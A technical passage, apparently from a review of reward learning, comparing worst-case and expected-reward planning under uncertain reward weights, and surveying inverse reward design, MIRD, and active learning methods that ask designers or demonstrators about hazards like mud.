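Arm 14 is the best choice on average, because the mean position of the 11 goals is 14.1. Arm 10 has the best worst case. The paper instead gives arms 16 and 11, which don't match its own formula. The method averages over past rounds because, if the opponent attacked only the agent's latest choice, the two could cycle between arms 0 and 20 forever.

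One least favourable prior puts half its probability on goal 0 and half on goal 20. Under this prior, arm 10 is the best choice on average, and goals 0 and 20 are its two worst cases, so arm 10 passes Kempthorne's test. The probability of goal 0 rises from 9% to 50% because an agent that ignored it could lose so much, not because of any new evidence that goal 0 is likely.

The same is true in a navigation task, where Eysenbach and colleagues placed nine zones between the start and the goal, each of which might add or subtract 10. The least favourable prior concentrated the penalties on the corner and centre zones, like a barricade. A zone's probability of being harmful therefore depended on where it was, not on what it was made of.

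A prior that reproduces a cautious rule on one map may not do so on another. Suppose roadworks lengthen the detour from 16 steps to 26, so that the robot should go around only if w is below −8. An expected-reward planner with a uniform prior from −10 to 0 still uses the mean, −5, and crosses the mud. A worst-case planner uses −10 and still goes around. To copy the cautious rule, the designer would have to compute a new prior for every map, so the robot's "belief" about mud would change whenever a road closed.

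Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise found that the worst prior depends on the setting and isn't generally the maximum-entropy one. In their simulations, approximately minimax policies were more robust across different priors than policies trained on a uniform prior. Designers therefore can't rely on an uninformative prior alone for robustness.

### Unseen terrain that is good

The two approaches also differ when the short path crosses brick instead of mud. If brick has the same uniform prior from −10 to 10 and its true value is 0 per cell, a worst-case planner takes the detour and loses 6. If the true value is 3 per cell, the planner loses 12.

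A designer who gives mud a prior mean of −5 and brick a prior mean of 0 avoids both losses, since an expected-reward planner then crosses the brick and goes around the mud. Computing a least favourable prior wouldn't produce these different means, because with the same range and the same map, brick and mud would get the same prior.

### When every route looks bad

So far the detour has crossed only familiar terrain, but in a new district it might cross unseen terrain too. Suppose it still takes 16 steps but now includes three cells of gravel. Gravel and mud both have uniform priors from −10 to 10. The robot can also stay where it is and fail its delivery, for a penalty of 25. The informed designer expects mud to be worth −5 and gravel 0.

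| Planning | Short path, two mud cells | Detour, three gravel cells | Stay put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, uniform priors | −10 | −16 | −25 | Mud |
| Worst fifth, uniform priors | −26 | −40 | −25 | Stay put |
| Worst case, uniform priors | −30 | −46 | −25 | Stay put |
| Mean, informed priors | −20 | −16 | −25 | Gravel |

The cautious robots don't move, although the gravel is probably fine. If the penalty for a failed delivery were 35 instead, both would drive through the mud. When no route is familiar, a cautious planner can only compare how many unfamiliar cells each route has, and the mud route has fewer even though it is more dangerous.

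A prior can still reproduce the decision to stay put, but only if its mean is below −7.5 for mud and below −3 for gravel. A designer with ordinary knowledge of gravel would have no reason to hold that belief.

### Harms that no feature describes

Neither the prior nor the planning rule helps if the robot's features leave out the harm. Suppose a loud robot can take either of two equally long asphalt roads, one of which runs past bedroom windows, and its features record only terrain and distance. Both roads have the same feature counts φ(ξ), so w·φ(ξ) is the same for both under every possible w. No prior over w, and no rule that plans from such a prior, can make the robot prefer the road away from the bedrooms.

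A harm that depends on a combination of features can be harder to notice. For example, a robot might have one feature for mud and another for slopes. It watches people drive freely over flat mud and up dry slopes, and learns that both weights are close to 0. The reward for a muddy slope is the sum of the two, so the robot becomes almost certain that muddy slopes are harmless too. Worst-case planning doesn't stop it from driving on them, because the posterior gives little probability to strongly negative weights. An informed prior against mud doesn't stop it either, because the demonstrations on flat mud outweigh the prior.

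If the designer adds a separate feature for muddy slopes, the data again don't reveal its weight. A cautious planning rule can then respond to that uncertainty, or an informed prior can give the weight a low mean. The designer doesn't always have to name the hazard, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland robot could avoid lava using only raw measurements.

A designer could therefore give the robot a long list of features and combinations to try to cover everything. But ten features already have 45 pairs, and the demonstrations will leave many of them out. Each missing pair adds uncertainty for a cautious planner, and with enough of them even an ordinary street looks too risky to drive down.

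## What a wrong prior costs, and collecting evidence instead

An informed prior can prevent many false alarms, but the designer may be wrong. In the example with the 10-step path through two cells of mud and the 16-step detour, if the designer expects a mud weight of −5 and the true weight is 0, the robot takes the detour and gets 6 less reward on every trip than it would by crossing the mud. If the designer is confident that the weight is near 0 and it is really −10, the robot crosses the mud and gets 14 less than it would on the detour.

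A robot that maximizes expected reward would also have crossed with a uniform prior from −10 to 10, but one that plans for the average of the worst fifth of values would have taken the detour. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that average is only −1.4, so the second robot would cross too.

### When demonstrations can correct the prior

Suppose mud is either harmless, with a weight of 0, or harmful, with a weight of −2, and the designer puts the odds at 99 to 1 that it is harmless. This time the training streets include mud. In each demonstration the driver chooses between one cell of asphalt, worth 0, and one cell of mud, and takes the asphalt. With β = 1, a driver with a mud weight of −2 does this with probability 0.88 and an indifferent driver with probability 0.5. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds of harm by

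0.88 / 0.5 ≈ 1.76

Eight demonstrations multiply the odds by 93, which is not quite enough to overturn the prior, and nine multiply them by 163, which is enough. The table shows the probability the robot assigns to mud being harmful.

| Demonstrations | Mud in training | No mud in training | Prior probability of harm is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 | 23% | 1% | 0% |
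| 9 | 62% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 90% | 1% | 0% |

When mud is present, fairly few demonstrations are enough to overturn even a very confident prior, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. A prior of 9,999 to 1 would take 17. The count of nine assumes that the driver never crosses the mud. Under this model, a driver with a mud weight of −2 still crosses it about one time in eight, and each crossing cancels the evidence from about two and a half avoidances, so the average would be closer to 15.

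If the streets have no mud, the demonstrations don't change the odds, and the robot still assigns 99% probability to mud being harmless no matter how many it watches.

If the prior rules out the true weight, more data can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the designer allows only 0 and 1 as mud weights and considers them equally likely. After seeing the driver avoid mud nine times, the robot assigns 99.6% probability to a weight of 0, even if the driver dreads mud.

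A designer can guard against this by reserving some probability for a broad prior. If nine tenths of the probability is on a mud weight of 0 and the rest is uniform from −10 to 10, demonstrations can still shift the robot's estimate towards any weight in that range. Even if there is no mud in training, the worst 5% of the distribution averages −5 instead of 0, so a planner that uses this average takes the detour.

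### How false confidence disables caution

A confident prior removes the uncertainty that cautious rules respond to, which is why Ellis and colleagues' entropy rule never applied to mud under the Dirichlet prior. At odds of 99 to 1, the normalised entropy is only 0.08, and other rules also respond weakly.

| Rule | Mud weight used at even odds | Mud weight used at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −0.02 |
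| Mean minus variance | −2 | −0.06 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −2 | −0.4 |
| Worst of ten samples | −2, almost always | 0, nine times in ten |

The robot avoids needless detours if the designer is right about mud. But its beliefs would be the same if the designer were wrong, so no rule that uses only those beliefs can detect the mistake.

### When the prior and the demonstrations conflict

Bayes' rule returns a posterior even when the prior and the demonstrations are incompatible. Suppose a Gaussian prior for the mud weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the demonstrations point to −4 with the same standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives a posterior with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The robot is more certain than either source alone would make it, even though its estimate is ten of the original standard deviations from both means.

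Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study conflicts between two reward functions learned from different sources. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. At least one of the learning methods has made a wrong assumption, and the robot can't tell which, so they want it to fall back on a broader distribution. A designer's informed guess could be one of the two sources. They propose four criteria for the combined distribution:

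- It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include the trade-offs in between. If one source cares mostly about a flight's price and the other mostly about its duration, a compromise flight should remain possible.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should too.
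- Where they lead to different behaviours, both should be about equally common.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights. It draws a random fraction b and simulates a set of trajectories, taking a fraction b of them from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second. It then fits a single reward function to the whole set with a version of maximum entropy IRL, and repeats this with new values of b. They prove that, in the simulated environment, following any of the resulting reward functions earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

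MIRD meets the last two criteria but not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents whose reward functions take each weight from one source or the other. This variant meets the first two criteria and the last, but only a weak form of the third.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the methods in a toy kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or turn flour directly into pasta. No step is reversible, and the planner uses a version of attainable utility preservation to keep its options open. One source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, while both gave pasta a small reward. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which can become either cake or toast. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, in case both sources had overrated their favourite and pasta was best. The better result depends on how much the designer trusts the sources, because an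 agent that relies on their agreement has less protection if both are wrong.

When both sources favoured cake, every method made cake except the one that multiplied Gaussians. The product has the same spread whether the sources agree or disagree, and here it left a 22% chance that cake was bad.

MIRD can lose the designer's warning about mud if the streets it simulates have none. Suppose the designer gives mud a weight of −5 and the reward learned from demonstrations gives it 0. Neither number would affect the fitted mud weight unless the program simulated streets with mud. A simpler method from the same paper picks each weight at random from one source or the other, so it would keep an even chance of −5.

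### Choosing what to ask

Instead of relying on the designer's guess, a robot could ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to correcting wrong rewards. Since people's time is limited, active learning methods choose the request with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew the weights w, because people sometimes answer inconsistently.

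The request might be for a demonstration from a particular starting point. In the next table, the mud weight is again 0 or −2. The shortcut crosses three cells of mud and reduces the travel penalty by 3.

| Driver's options | Gain at even odds | Gain at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One cell of asphalt or one of mud | 0.13 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Asphalt detour or muddy shortcut | 0.72 bits | 0.04 bits |
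| No mud available | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut is a better test because a driver who considers mud harmless would usually take it. Each time the driver avoids it, the odds that mud is harmful rise by a factor of 20, so overturning the 99-to-1 prior takes two such demonstrations instead of nine. But a confident prior also makes asking look less worthwhile, cutting the expected gain from asking by a factor of about 28 in the first row.

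*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asks the designer to choose between reward functions. For example, Alice is writing a reward for a flight-booking agent and forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the agent never picks one in training. When she is offered two flawed reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, her choice reveals that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. In simulations with 20 features, actively chosen questions led to much better plans on new problems than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design. Questions about the training environment could reveal Alice's preference only because overnight flights were among the options there.

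### Tests of active learning

Bajgar and colleagues show why the second term in the formula matters. Their gridworld has mud, water, lava and a "jail" cell that an agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert's choice there is completely unpredictable. An earlier method, which asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are most uncertain, kept choosing the jail and learned nothing useful. Knowing the reward would not make the expert's choice in the jail any easier to predict, so the two terms cancel and the expected information gain there is zero. Methods based on information gain learned an optimal policy within 10 requests in all 16 runs. The prior already ruled out positive weights for the three hazards, so the demonstrations only had to show how bad each one was.

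One of these methods, PAC-EIG, seeks information about whether the robot's chosen actions are correct, not about the reward. It aims for a "probably approximately correct" policy, whose return has at least a 1 − δ probability of being within ε of the best possible. Bajgar and colleagues prove a limit on the expected number of requests, but it is far too loose for planning how many to make. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε and δ both 0.1, the limit exceeds a trillion requests. In their 10-by-10 gridworlds, a variant that concentrates on states the robot is expected to visit met the 0.1 targets by the 50th request.

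That probability comes from the robot's own posterior, so a robot with a wrong prior can meet the criterion without any evidence. A robot that starts out 99% sure mud is harmless already meets the criterion for crossing it at δ = 0.05, even if mud is actually harmful.

The August 2026 paper *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar effect when an approximation causes the false confidence. In small gridworlds, its method learned almost as well as a near-exact sampler from up to 30 requests, while AVRIL, the older approximation, stopped improving after about 10. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for the new method. The paper suggests that AVRIL's uncertainty did not update enough to guide further requests.

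The new method also works in larger environments. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, it started with one expert trajectory and requested 10-step demonstrations from states it chose out of 100. Requests chosen by information gain led to much better landings than random requests, and so did requests chosen by a rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018), which picks states where the robot's policy might be much worse than the best one.

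### Questions after deployment

In active inverse reward design, the robot asks all its questions about one training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) continues the questions after deployment. The robot saves the environments it encounters until it has a batch, then asks which of several reward functions works best in each one. It carries its updated belief about the reward into the next batch and plans cautiously in the meantime.

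In one simulation, each of six batches introduced new features. The robot asked two questions per batch and received a separate answer for each of five maps. It reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

But 40 answers cover only four of the six batches, so the last features had not yet appeared. Perhaps the test maps didn't depend on them. Or the robot may have been choosing from a finite list of candidate rewards, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments. Once it had ruled out every candidate but one, it would have the weights of unseen features too. A real robot has no such list, so the result may overstate how quickly it could learn about new terrain.

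A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers. A person answering instead would have to judge unfamiliar reward functions on every map. When Liampas tried using one answer for a whole batch, the robot's belief never settled on a single reward.

Acting cautiously between questions also has risks. One of the planners subtracts the variance of a state's reward from its mean, and Liampas warns that a strong variance penalty could make a robot prefer a certain harm to an uncertain benefit. Even with a coefficient of 1, the planner would choose a sure loss of 5 over a plan with a mean reward of +1 and a standard deviation of 3, because that plan scores 1 − 9 = −8.

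### Hazards that appear only after deployment

Before deployment, the village robot could ask about mud only if someone thought to include mud in the questions. This takes less knowledge than an informed prior, because the designer doesn't need an opinion on whether mud is harmful. The designer could draw a practice map with mud and let drivers show whether it is. The robot also needs a feature that distinguishes mud from other ground.

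If nobody anticipated mud, the robot's prior and planning rule determine what it does when it first encounters some. It can stop and ask if it recognises the ground as unfamiliar, someone is available, and waiting is safe. If it asks its questions in batches, the answers come later. If five maps in a row contain mud and each crossing carries a 10% chance of sinking, a robot that crosses every time has a 41% chance of sinking before it asks its first question about mud.
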